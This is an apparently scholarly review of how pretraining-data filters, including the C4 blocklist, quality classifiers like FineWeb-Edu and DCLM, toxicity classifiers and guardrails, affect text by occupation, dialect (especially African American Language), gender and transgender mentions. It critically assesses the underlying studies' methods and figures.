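The link with wealth is the least certain of these findings. Home values no longer had a significant effect when the regression included each school's racial makeup. When it included the local Republican vote share instead, neither home values nor rural location had a significant effect. These variables are so closely correlated that a regression can't cleanly separate their effects. Education and school size remained significant in every version. Public schools also scored 1.5 points higher than private schools, which would be unexpected if the classifier simply tracked wealth.

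Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation among schools. The sample leaves out schools too poor to run a website and probably some of the richest, which may have their own publishing platforms. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that adding both groups would continue the trend, but they couldn't test this.

### Whether the gap reflects worse writing

Gururangan and colleagues found that the classifier's scores hardly followed news reliability, exam grades or literary prizes. This weakens the argument that a good filter ought to rank articles from well-funded schools higher because their students write better. One article, which falsely claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death, scored 0.93. On the TOEFL essays, the question and the examiner's grade together explained 71% of the variation in the classifier's scores, but nearly all of that came from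 the question.

Still, nobody graded the school articles or the web pages in Lucy and colleagues' study, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in quality. A random page from a realtor's site might well be a property listing or standard advertising text, which many readers would be happy to see a filter remove. To settle this, people would need to rate pages by writers in different occupations without knowing who wrote them.

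### Topic or status

In both studies, subject matter affected scores more than the writer's circumstances did. Gururangan and colleagues analyzed 10,000 student opinion pieces and found that those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, while those about sports scored 25 points higher. A student at the rural school in the example could more than close the gap with the urban school by writing about the election instead of food. The regression on schools did not control for topic, so the urban advantage might exist partly because students in cities write more about national politics.

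Lucy and colleagues tested the role of topic directly by predicting each filter's score for a page from the page's length and the site's topic, continent, type of owner and whether it was located in one of the main English-speaking countries. With the copy of GPT-3's filter, sites about news and media scored almost one standard deviation higher than sites about cleaning and repair services. Sites owned by individuals and sites owned by organizations differed by 0.12 standard deviations, and no two continents differed by more than 0.09.

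Even so, these variables together explained only 12% of the variance in the GPT-3 copy's scores and 4% in the Wikipedia classifier's, with the other three scoring filters in between. Other features of a page evidently account for most of its score. These figures may understate the importance of topic, because the researchers took each site's topic from its "about" page, while the filter scored a different page, which could have been about anything.

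Other results are evidence against a general bias toward the powerful. The GPT-3 copy placed 15% of individuals' pages in the top tenth but only 8% of organizations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected organizations to do better because they can pay for editors. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and many came from online shops. The LLaMA copy was the exception, slightly favoring organizations once topic was held constant.

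The researchers also found no reliable link between a country's gross domestic product and its pages' scores. Three of the filters' scores seemed at first to be linked to it, but the link disappeared when the researchers left out China. This is weaker evidence about social standing than it looks, because someone who runs an English-language website in a poor country may be well off by local standards.

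Topic alone, not status, might explain how the filters sort pages. Realtors' pages would score low because Wikipedia and popular Reddit links contain little about selling houses, and game developers' pages would score high because Reddit users like games. The scores partly support this explanation. Low-scoring topics include real estate, insurance and marketing as well as cleaning, and high-scoring topics include bands as well as university research. Gopher's rules, which don't compare pages with reference texts, removed 22% of pages from cleaning and repair sites, a smaller share than for most other topics.

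People write about their work, which is a problem for this conclusion. A filter that removes text about cleaning will remove a lot of what cleaners write, even if no one intended it. Holding topic constant would hide this effect, much as comparing men and women in the same job hides any part of a pay gap that comes from who gets which job.

Lucy and colleagues identified the vocabulary typical of each role and looked at the pages that used more of it than average. In roles that already scored high, these pages tended to score even higher, but in the lowest-scoring roles they scored no better than other pages, or worse. If this holds for individual occupations, a historian's page would score higher for being about history, but a home inspector's page would not score higher for being about home inspection.

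This counts as a small status effect for someone who wants to know whose writing is missing from the training data, whatever the mechanism. The mechanism matters much more to a developer who wants to fix the problem, because restoring the missing topics would not require any information about authors. It also matters for the rest of the bias argument, because a filter that responded only to topic would not change the odds ratio between gender and cleaning.

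A direct test would compare how filters treat pages on the same topic by people in high- and low-prestige occupations. Lucy and colleagues' regressions include neither occupation nor prestige, and no later study seems to have made this comparison.

### Newer filters

The filters in these two studies date from 2019 to 2023, and developers have since moved toward classifiers trained on a language model's ratings. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ran one such filter on the websites that Lucy and colleagues had studied. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of texts on four criteria, trained a smaller model to reproduce its choices, and used the smaller model's scores to select 10% of the pages.

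When the filter selected pages by how much expertise they required, it kept 22% of those by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by quilters, crafters and self-described "mommies". When it selected by the number of facts, it kept 19% of pages by postdoctoral fellows, 7% of those by seamstresses and 6% of those by manicurists. Retention appears to rise with occupational or social status, and the researchers note that several of the roles with low retention are conventionally female.

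The other two criteria gave different results, so which occupations a filter favors depends heavily on how it defines quality. Selecting for educational value favored pathologists and classroom teachers and disfavored drummers and DJs. Selecting for writing style disfavored YouTubers and system administrators and favored wedding planners, whose pages the Wikipedia classifier had removed more than any other role's.

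Wettig, Gupta and colleagues found these rates slightly more even overall than those in the earlier study. However, they selected pages at random, favoring those with higher scores, so low-scoring pages still had some chance of being included. When they took only the highest-scoring pages, the differences between groups became much larger. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM use strict cutoffs, so the more even rates may not apply to them.

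No published audit appears to have tested FineWeb-Edu or DCLM on writers grouped by occupation or class. *Data Caricatures* (2025) covers both filters but groups text by dialect. Stranisci and colleagues grouped mentions by gender and region and studied toxicity filters and blocklists. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of people named in sentences that harm filters flagged, not those of the writers, and left quality filters out of that analysis. Among Western women in the flagged text, the most frequent occupation was "pornographic actor", which is not among the most common for Western women in their full data. This is some evidence of how harm filters react to sexual words, but little evidence about class.

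The closest substitute for evidence on writers' standing is evidence on page topics. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 types of page. They selected each filter's highest-scoring 30 billion tokens and compared the mix of topics and page types before and after.

| Share of tokens | Before selection | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
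|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Finance and business | 7.5% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Fashion and beauty | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Industrial, including farming and mining | 1.7% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Personal "about" pages | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

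Hairdressers and manicurists presumably write a fair amount of the fashion and beauty text, and both filters cut it severely. But FineWeb-Edu also halved the share of finance and business and raised that of industrial topics, which doesn't fit a simple preference for high-status work. Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb-Edu, also found that it reduced the share of business, finance and law. FineWeb-Edu cut the share of forums and comments, the
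type of page the housekeeper in the first section posted on, by almost half, while DCLM raised it by half.

Topic doesn't fully explain the newer filters' scores either. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from failing the usual cutoff of 3 to passing it. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas checked.

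The rewriting may have changed some of the content, and the study lacks data on who wrote the original pages. But its results suggest how class could matter within a single topic. If people with more schooling tend to write in a more encyclopedic style, their posts about cleaning a hotel room would be more likely to pass the filter than equally informative posts by other people. An outside researcher could test this at little expense by scoring the websites Lucy and colleagues studied with both classifiers and comparing occupations within each topic. Lucy and colleagues released the websites with the owners' occupations attached, and both classifiers are public.

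## How filters treat dialect and mentions of women and minorities

Dialect and identity are easier to study than occupation because researchers don't need to find out who wrote each page. A program can estimate a page's dialect from its words and look up the people the page names. Filters treat dialect, which is evidence about who wrote a page, quite differently from mentions, which are evidence about whom the page describes.

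### The C4 blocklist

The best-known result comes from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, which compares C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, which is 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

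The C4 researchers estimated dialect with a statistical model that an earlier team had trained on 60 million tweets. That team inferred each tweet's dialect from census data on race and ethnicity for the place where its author posted it, according to *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021). The model estimates the probability that a text is in African American, Hispanic-aligned, white-aligned or "other" English, and the C4 researchers assigned each document to the most probable category.

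The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labeled as AAL and 32% of those labeled as Hispanic-aligned English. It removed only 6.2% of white-aligned documents and 7.2% of the rest.

Part of the reason is the list itself, which was made to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. It includes a form of a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use without offense. It also includes "sex", but when the researchers grouped 100,000 removed documents by vocabulary, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups.

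Among identity terms, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in removed documents, ahead of terms for race and ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was therefore text the blocklist was meant to catch, but the rest included pages about same-sex marriage and dating. The blocklist also missed some text. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* cites a Washington Post finding that C4 still contained "swastika", a word on the list, more than 72,000 times.

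The 42% figure covers only the blocklist, which is one step of C4's pipeline. C4's developers had already dropped every page that a language classifier gave less than a 99% probability of being English, and every line that lacked closing punctuation. Either rule could have removed a lot of AAL, but the study did not measure their effects by dialect.

### AAL in twelve corpora

*Data Caricatures* applied the same dialect model to 12 corpora, including *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows some of the results and the main filters each developer used.

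| Corpus | Main filters | Share of documents labeled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Very light filtering | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | Rules | 0.12% |
| Dolma | Rules and toxicity classifiers | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | Rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | Rules and blocklist | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Rules, including one against short lines | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Rules and a quality classifier | 0.01% |
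| RedPajama, first version | Wikipedia-based classifier | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb's rules and an educational classifier | 0.0009% |

The two C4 rows roughly confirm the earlier result. The blocklist cut the number of AAL documents by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. But only about one document in 900 was in AAL even without the blocklist, so most of AAL's scarcity has other causes, such as the sources of the text or the earlier filters.

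Comparing FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb isolates the effect of the educational classifier, which cut AAL's share by a factor of about 30. A document labeled AAL was therefore about 30 times less likely to be selected than the average FineWeb document. By the same measure, the C4 blocklist, which has attracted much more criticism, made AAL documents only about a third less likely than average to survive.

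Differences between unrelated corpora are harder to interpret. Dolma's relatively high share might come from its lack of a quality classifier, but the corpus also includes 377 million documents from Reddit. FineWeb's share is low for a corpus filtered only by rules, perhaps because its rule against short lines removes song lyrics. The RedPajama-v2 figure is also uncertain, because the published estimate is 0.18%, plus or minus 0.09 percentage points, but the paper's counts (684,099 of about 176 million sampled documents) give 0.39%.

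### How often the AAL label is right

All these shares depend on a model trained on tweets, and its scores can reflect topics and names as well as grammar. *How AI Fails* (2025), a paper about a teaching tool on dialect bias, prints some of the tweets with their scores. A tweet supporting the University of Alabama's football team with "Roll Tide Roll!!!" gets a 97.5% probability of being white-aligned, although nothing in its grammar distinguishes it from AAL.

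To check the model's labels, *Data Caricatures* had three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics read 1,054 texts from C4 and its version without the blocklist, and judge whether each contained recognizable features of AAL. They agreed with one another fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They often disagreed with the model, and more so when the model was more confident.

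| Model's probability that a text is AAL | Texts the speakers confirmed |
|---|---|
| 50–60% | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 30.9% |
| 90% or more | 23.0% |

Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne. A page filled with rappers' names to attract search traffic contains more of the words the model associates with Black neighborhoods than an ordinary conversation does, which would explain why accuracy fell as the model's confidence rose.

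The speakers also read only texts with at least a 50% probability of being AAL, but the model counted a document as AAL if it scored higher for AAL than for the other three categories. About 60,000 documents reached 50%, compared with the 280,604 labeled AAL in C4, so the label's accuracy is unknown for roughly four-fifths of them. The model can also miss AAL in a mostly mainstream document, for example in a quotation in a news story.

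These errors probably don't change the conclusion that AAL is rare in pretraining data. They matter more for the claim that filters remove it. If more than half of the "AAL" in FineWeb is keyword spam and lists of artists, the educational classifier's thirtyfold cut comes partly from removing text it was meant to remove. A better estimate would require native speakers to label samples from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu separately.

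### What the surviving text is like

A text can contain genuine features of AAL without having been written by an AAL speaker. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found such features were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those (70%) did not seem to have a human author. Others were posts from company accounts imitating the style, including one that told customers to "ball out" by clicking a link. One text was in Hawaiian Creole, which shares some features with AAL.

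Song lyrics are another source of text labeled AAL. About 12% of the documents with that label in C4, and 15% in the version without the blocklist, shared a run of at least eight tokens with a large collection of hip-hop lyrics. The researchers consider this a low estimate because their collection is incomplete and spelling varies. But some of the matches could be ordinary phrases, since eight tokens is a short run.

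The annotators also said that 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4 would be inappropriate for a language model to write, and that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both figures were higher without the blocklist, so the blocklist removed some text that AAL speakers disliked. Neither figure is very reliable, because agreement among the three annotators was slight on appropriateness (a kappa of 0.19) and no better than chance on stereotypes (−0.02). Some of the texts they objected to had passed the blocklist because the writer had misspelled a swear word or replaced letters with asterisks.

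The blocklist changed which grammatical features of AAL were common, as well as how much AAL remained. A second program looked for 17 of these features, such as the habitual *be* in "he be driving". All of them became less frequent after the blocklist was applied, some more than others. Leaving out *is* or *are*, as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and far less prominent afterward. A word list can't detect grammar, so the pages that used this form presumably also contained more of the listed words. *Data Caricatures* suggests that such shifts could affect some AAL speakers more than others, such as Southern or working-class speakers. The study couldn't test this because it had no information about individual writers.

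### Sixteen filters compared

The same researchers then tested 16 filters directly. These included an English-language classifier, Dolma's toxicity classifier, several reference classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's classifier and methods that prompt a large language model to rate each text. The researchers seem to have counted each of the four QuRating criteria as a separate filter, so the 16 are not fully independent.

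For the first test, the researchers took documents from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect model rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, plus an equal number rated at least 80% likely to be white-aligned. They ran all 16 filters on both sets and compared average scores. Thirteen, including the language and toxicity classifiers, favored white-aligned English.

Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text. This is surprising, since Wikipedia's style is very different from everyday AAL. The developers of the first version of RedPajama also used a Wikipedia-based classifier, yet their dataset had one of the lowest shares of AAL. A possible explanation is that much of the "AAL" sample consisted of pages about musicians, whom Wikipedia also covers at length.

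The test has the same labeling problem as the corpus counts. In C4, native speakers confirmed as AAL no more than 31% of the texts that the model rated at least 80% likely to be AAL. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the AAL sample was not AAL. The sample's documents were also about a third shorter than the white-aligned ones, and many filters penalize short pages.

A second test avoided this problem by using text from known sources: transcripts of conversations with AAL speakers, hip-hop lyrics, and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters favored the transcripts over the other two sources, and 12 favored tweets over lyrics. The test had no matching texts in mainstream English, so it can't show how much filters penalize AAL within any one kind of text. The researchers point out that transcripts like these are scarce online. Developers might therefore get more AAL by finding new sources than by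 adjusting filters.

Neither test fully separates dialect from content. Researchers could do so by having a fluent speaker write the same passage in both varieties and comparing the scores.

### The Dolma team's check

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing* reviews earlier findings that programs for detecting abuse rate AAL as more toxic, which leads moderation systems to suppress Black authors more often. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge in their Dolma paper that existing methods discriminate against minority groups, but they still trained two classifiers on a public set of labeled comments, one for hate and one for sexual content, and removed every sentence that scored above a cutoff.

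Stranisci and Hardmeier identify Dolma as a rare case in which developers tested their toxicity classifier on different kinds of English. The test compared English from different countries, which was sensible because a filter could easily mistake Jamaican or Indian English for abuse. But it left out AAL, the dialect for which bias in such classifiers is best documented. *Data Caricatures* later made the comparison with AAL, with the labeling problems described above, and found that Dolma's classifier favored white-aligned text.

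Soldaini and colleagues took a more cautious approach, filtering web pages with rules about form rather than a quality classifier. They also object to the term "quality filter", arguing that such filters select text by "inherently ideological" criteria.

### Mentions of women and men

Besides surveying technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier tested how filters treat mentions of real people. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 crawl and used software to find the people named in them. They looked up the names in a database of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikidata. Their study uses "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonized countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

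An average sample contained 128,025 mentions, and 21% were of women. This imbalance existed before any of the seven filters ran and partly reflects who has a Wikidata entry. The table gives the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
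| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as model | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as model | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters target harmful text, and most of them removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. C4's blocklist removed mentions of Western women nearly twice as often as mentions of Western men, Dolma's classifier three times as often, and profanity-check four times as often. The exception is Perspective API, which flagged so few sentences that its differences could easily be chance. It flagged 0.13% of mentions of Western women, or about 29 in an average sample.

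Origin had a less consistent effect. Hatebase removed mentions of post-colonial people more often than mentions of Western people, but C4's blocklist did the reverse for both women and men. These results only weakly support the idea that harm filters generally remove mentions of minorities more often. But the study grouped together people as different as Indian politicians and African American singers, so it could have missed a strong effect on a smaller group.

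The words that triggered the lists explain some of this. The five most frequent matches for C4's blocklist were sexual or anatomical terms, including "sex", "porn" and "nude". The top match, "dick", is also a man's nickname, so the list probably removed some harmless sentences about men called Dick, which would have narrowed the gap between women and men. Hatebase's top matches included "slave" and "blacks", but also "married to", which is not a slur.

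The occupations of the people mentioned show the same pattern. Most mentions of men were of actors, writers and politicians, both in the whole sample and among the flagged sentences. For Western women, the most common occupation in flagged sentences was "pornographic actor", followed by "actor", "film actor", "film director" and "television actor". For post-colonial women, the most common were "actor", "film actor", "singer", "model" and "writer", although "model" was not among their five most common occupations overall. Much of what these filters removed about women was therefore connected with sex or appearance. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text is not necessarily bad, although it makes women scarcer in the data.

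The two quality classifiers reversed the pattern. Both were simple copies of GPT-3's method. One used Wikipedia as its example of good text, and the other used OpenWebText, a public imitation of the Reddit-linked pages OpenAI used. The OpenWebText classifier removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women.

These percentages are much larger than those for the harm filters, so they affect the final corpus more. At these rates, the OpenWebText classifier alone would raise women's share of mentions in the average sample from 21.5% to 24.7%, while C4's blocklist alone would lower it to 21.2%. Using both would give about 24.4%, if the two filters acted independently. On this evidence, filtering as a whole made well-known women slightly more visible.

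This result might not apply to newer quality filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not test the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifiers, which favor different topics than the copies of GPT-3's filter do.

### Transgender people and other groups

Stranisci and colleagues extended this work in their 2026 audit, which looked for words about gender and nationality as well as named people. They tested C4's blocklist, Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a language model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use.

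| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

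The rates here are high because the audit calculated them only on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. In the first row, the blocklist's rate of three-quarters means that sexual vocabulary was the usual reason for flagging a sentence about transgender people. The rate doesn't show how often the filters flag such sentences in ordinary web text. In the earlier experiment, the same blocklist removed only 2% to 4% of mentions.

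If every sentence in the sample had triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. The rates for men add up to only 77%, so the published description of the sample can't be quite right. The comparison between groups may still hold, but the percentages are hard to interpret until the researchers clarify what they are percentages of.

The difference between transgender and cisgender mentions comes entirely from the blocklist and the guardrails. Dolma's classifier and Hatebase flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender mentions. Two of the guardrails agreed moderately well with the blocklist (kappas of about 0.5), so the guardrails are not fully independent evidence. All of these systems react to sexual content, and pornographic sites often use "transgender" and similar words as labels. Some of the flagging is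 therefore probably correct, but the audit does not separate pornography from other text about transgender people.

The audit's most extreme result is for Central America, which in the United Nations scheme includes Mexico. C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned the region, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%. Llama Guard's rate for other regions combined was 26.2%. Stranisci and colleagues present this as evidence that filters and guardrails erase Central Americans.

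The audit does not report how many distinct pages the figure is based on, and this matters a great deal. There were probably enough sentences, since Hatebase's rate of 0.2% for the region would be impossible with fewer than about 400. But if one pornographic site repeated the same caption about Mexican women several hundred times, each copy would count as a separate sentence, and any filter that flagged one copy would flag them all. The audit describes no step for removing duplicates, and its confidence intervals for these rates treat each sentence as independent. The researchers did account for sentences coming from the same document when they measured agreement between systems.

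The figures suggest that the sample is repetitive. Ordinary text about a region of nearly 200 million people would cover football, elections, recipes and holidays, and it is hard to see why a list of rude words would match 99% of it. Systems that usually agree only moderately also flagged nearly all of the same sentences. A recount with one sentence per page would settle whether repetition explains the 99% figure, which until then is poor evidence of bias against Central Americans.

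The audit's human judgments are more useful, even though they come from only two annotators. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged. They agreed with each other 85% of the time, with a moderate kappa of 0.46. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information, such as a description of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, which Dolma's classifier had flagged.

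The annotators applied a generous standard, however. They recommended keeping some advertisements for escorts because removing them would make sex workers less visible. No filter had flagged the example the paper prints, so it doesn't count toward the 88.5%, but it suggests that the annotators would keep text many developers would want to remove. People choosing training data for a children's tutor might have kept much less. The finding that filters often flag harmless sentences is convincing, but the exact rate depends on who judges which sentences are harmless.

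### Why quality and toxicity filters pull in opposite directions

Quality and toxicity filters can have opposite effects on the same group because they respond to different features of text. Blocklists and toxicity classifiers react mostly to particular words. Sexual words appear more often near women's names, at least in part because of pornography, so these filters remove more mentions of women. A few sexual words make little difference to a quality classifier if the rest of the page reads like an article.

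Stranisci and Hardmeier's data support this explanation. Their OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the harm filters had flagged. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences were therefore more likely than average to pass quality filtering, perhaps because swearing and sex appear in reviews, fiction and news reports but rarely in product listings and website menus. A toxicity filter would remove about a quarter more sentences per million after the OpenWebText filter than it would from the raw crawl.

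Nobody has tested why the quality classifiers removed more mentions of men, but one possible reason is the format of the pages. A page of football results might name forty men in fragments that look nothing like an encyclopedia entry, and a filter that drops the page removes all forty mentions. If women appear more often in profiles and interviews, the same filter would keep more mentions of women without responding to gender.

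Word lists and quality classifiers both tend to filter out African American Language (AAL). Word lists catch its reclaimed slurs and casual swearing, and most quality classifiers score it lower because it differs from edited prose. Text that mentions women can be written in the standard English that quality classifiers favor, but someone who writes in AAL can't switch to that style without giving up the dialect.

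## Whether the remaining text describes groups differently

The second claim is that filtering changes how the remaining text describes people. Penedo and colleagues published one of the few direct comparisons of text before and after a recent quality filter, measuring word associations in both FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu.

### How the FineWeb team measured associations

The team took a random sample of about 10 billion tokens from each corpus and examined 11 words: "man", "woman" and "non-binary" for gender, "old" and "young" for age, and six words for religious groups, including "atheist". To find out which other words went with each of these, they used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a measure that search engines have long used to pick out the words that characterize a page. Its standard form is:

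TF-IDF = (times the word occurs on the page) × ln(number of pages / number of pages containing the word)

The second factor reduces the score of words that occur on many pages. Suppose that in a sample of 10 million pages, 3 million contain "said" and 50,000 contain "pregnancy". A page that uses "said" four times and "pregnancy" once gets 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 for "said" and 1 × 5.3 = 5.3 for "pregnancy", so the rarer word counts slightly more.

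For each of the 11 words, the analysis had five steps:

1. List every word that occurs at least twice in the sample.
2. Collect all the pages that contain the chosen word, such as "woman".
3. Calculate TF-IDF for every listed word on those pages.
4. Subtract the average TF-IDF of all the words.
5. Keep the words that score above zero and rank them.

These are the words that the team reports for the two most common gender terms:

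| | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with "man" | god, police, said, good | god and, more weakly, war, great, king |
| Pages with "woman" | said, women, police, life, love, dating, family | pregnancy, cancer, mother, children, family |

The associations of religion words changed too. In FineWeb, these words tended to appear with "online", "singles", "sex" and "girls", and "Jewish" had an especially strong link to "dating". Dating sites that advertise by religion are the obvious source. Penedo and colleagues report that FineWeb-Edu's associations have less to do with intimacy, but they don't list the religion associations or give scores for them. They describe the gender, religion and age biases as not strong overall.

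### The change in topics

The same team also compared the topics of the two corpora. They took 50,000 pages from each, used a program to group pages with similar content, and had a language model name the 100 densest groups. The table shows some of the largest changes and some smaller ones relevant to the word lists.

| Topic | Change in share of pages, FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|
| Education, learning, teaching | +3.2 points |
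| History, culture, politics | +2.2 |
| Health, medicine, biology | +1.8 |
| History, royalty, philosophy | +1.2 |
| History, religion, culture | +1.0 |
| History, war, military | +0.9 |
| Dating, relationships, places | −0.5 |
| Crime, law, police | −1.2 |
| Fashion, clothing, accessories | −1.3 |
| Places, travel, real estate | −2.5 |
| Entertainment, film, theater | −2.8 |
| Business, finance, law | −3.2 |

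Nearly every change in the word lists matches a change in how common a topic was. "Police" disappeared from both lists as crime pages became rarer, and "dating" disappeared from the list for "woman" as dating pages became rarer. "King" and "war" appeared as history pages became more common, and "pregnancy" and "cancer" appeared as medical pages did. The filter may therefore have treated pages about women and men exactly alike within each topic.

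Suppose a corpus has 1,000 dating pages and 500 pregnancy pages that contain "woman", and 600 dating pages and 50 pregnancy pages that contain "man". A filter that keeps 1% of dating pages and 20% of pregnancy pages leaves 10 dating pages and 100 pregnancy pages for "woman", and 6 and 10 for "man". Most of the pages with "woman" are now about pregnancy instead of dating, so the list of words that appear most often with "woman" changes. But the odds ratio linking "woman" to pregnancy, which is the association that matters for stereotyping by topic, is still 6.

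Such a shift could still affect a model's stories about women, because the usual subject of pages about women has changed.

### Less bias, more, or a different kind

One could call the change an improvement. Much of the text that links "woman" to "dating", or "Jewish" to "singles", is probably advertising, and the educational filter removed a lot of it. Few people would want a model to associate either word mainly with dating.

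This could also be seen as a step backward, because in FineWeb-Edu "woman" is associated with childbearing, illness and family, and "man" with God, war and kings. These associations resemble a traditional division between private and public life, and a reader who objects to the first list may object equally to the second.

But several of these words are hard to call stereotypes. Pages about pregnancy mention women because women are usually the ones who get pregnant, and a health page that avoided the word would be worse. Penedo and colleagues call the new associations "more expected from educational content of history and health", which is a fair description but doesn't settle whether they are harmless. A model would be stereotyping if it assumed that a woman in an unrelated story was a mother or a patient, and word lists can't show whether it does. The evidence supports the claim that the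 kind of association changed, but not that bias rose or fell.

The lists are also easy to misread, because the method's fourth step compares each word with other words, not with the same word on pages about another group. "Said" and "police" appear on FineWeb's lists for both "man" and "woman", so they don't distinguish the two. "Family" appears only on the list for "woman", but that alone doesn't show how much more often it occurs on pages with "woman" than on pages with "man".

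Counting by page adds noise. A page on which a male surgeon discusses a woman's cancer links "woman" to "cancer" and perhaps to "surgeon", although the surgeon is a man. "Man" can also mean humanity, especially in the older religious and historical writing that an educational filter might favor. A profile of a female engineer that uses "she" but never "woman" isn't counted.

The most serious gap for the argument about low-status text is occupation. Apart from "police" and "king", none of the reported words names a job. No published study seems to have counted how often occupations appear with women and men in the same crawl before and after a quality filter. Every page in FineWeb-Edu is also in FineWeb, and both are public, so it wouldn't be hard to calculate the retention rates for mentions of female cleaners, male cleaners, female surgeons and male surgeons.

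### Other measurements of web text

Some other studies compare groups directly but don't compare a corpus before and after filtering. *The Pile* counted how often each word shared a sentence with "he" and with "she", took the difference, and gave more weight to common words. "Military", "criminal" and "offensive" leaned strongly toward "he", and "little", "married", "sexual" and "happy" toward "she". It found no significant difference in how positive the words around "he" and "she" were. So the link between men and war is not limited to educational text, and a corpus can contain clear gender associations without describing either gender more positively.

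Counts like these are hard to use for rare words. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) reports that 66% of the distinct words in the Pile occur near "he" at least once and 44% occur near "she", but only 42% occur near both, so a researcher can't compare the two pronouns for most of the vocabulary. Filtering could make this worse for unusual occupations, because a smaller corpus has fewer mentions of each one.

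In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025), Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues studied race and other characteristics in more than 3 million English documents from Common Crawl. They first calculated how likely a word is to appear in a sentence that mentions one group, divided by the average across comparable groups. The results were not very informative. For example, the top words for "Arab" were mostly names of places and peoples, such as "Palestinian" and "Lebanon".

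The researchers then trained a classifier to judge each sentence's "regard", meaning whether it presents the group positively, negatively or neutrally. Combining regard with the ratio revealed more familiar stereotypes. "Terrorist" and "bomb" were associated with negative sentences about Arab people, and "generosity" and "hospitality" with positive ones. Over 20% of sentences about white people were negative, the highest share for any racial group, often because the sentences were about racists and white supremacists.

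Regard is a crude category, however. The negative words for Black people included "fatally", "cops", "shot" and "breathe", which look like words from news reports about police killings. Reporting an injustice is different from insulting its victim, and a filter that treated them alike would remove both. The classifier also learned from another language model's judgments, so it may share that model's biases.

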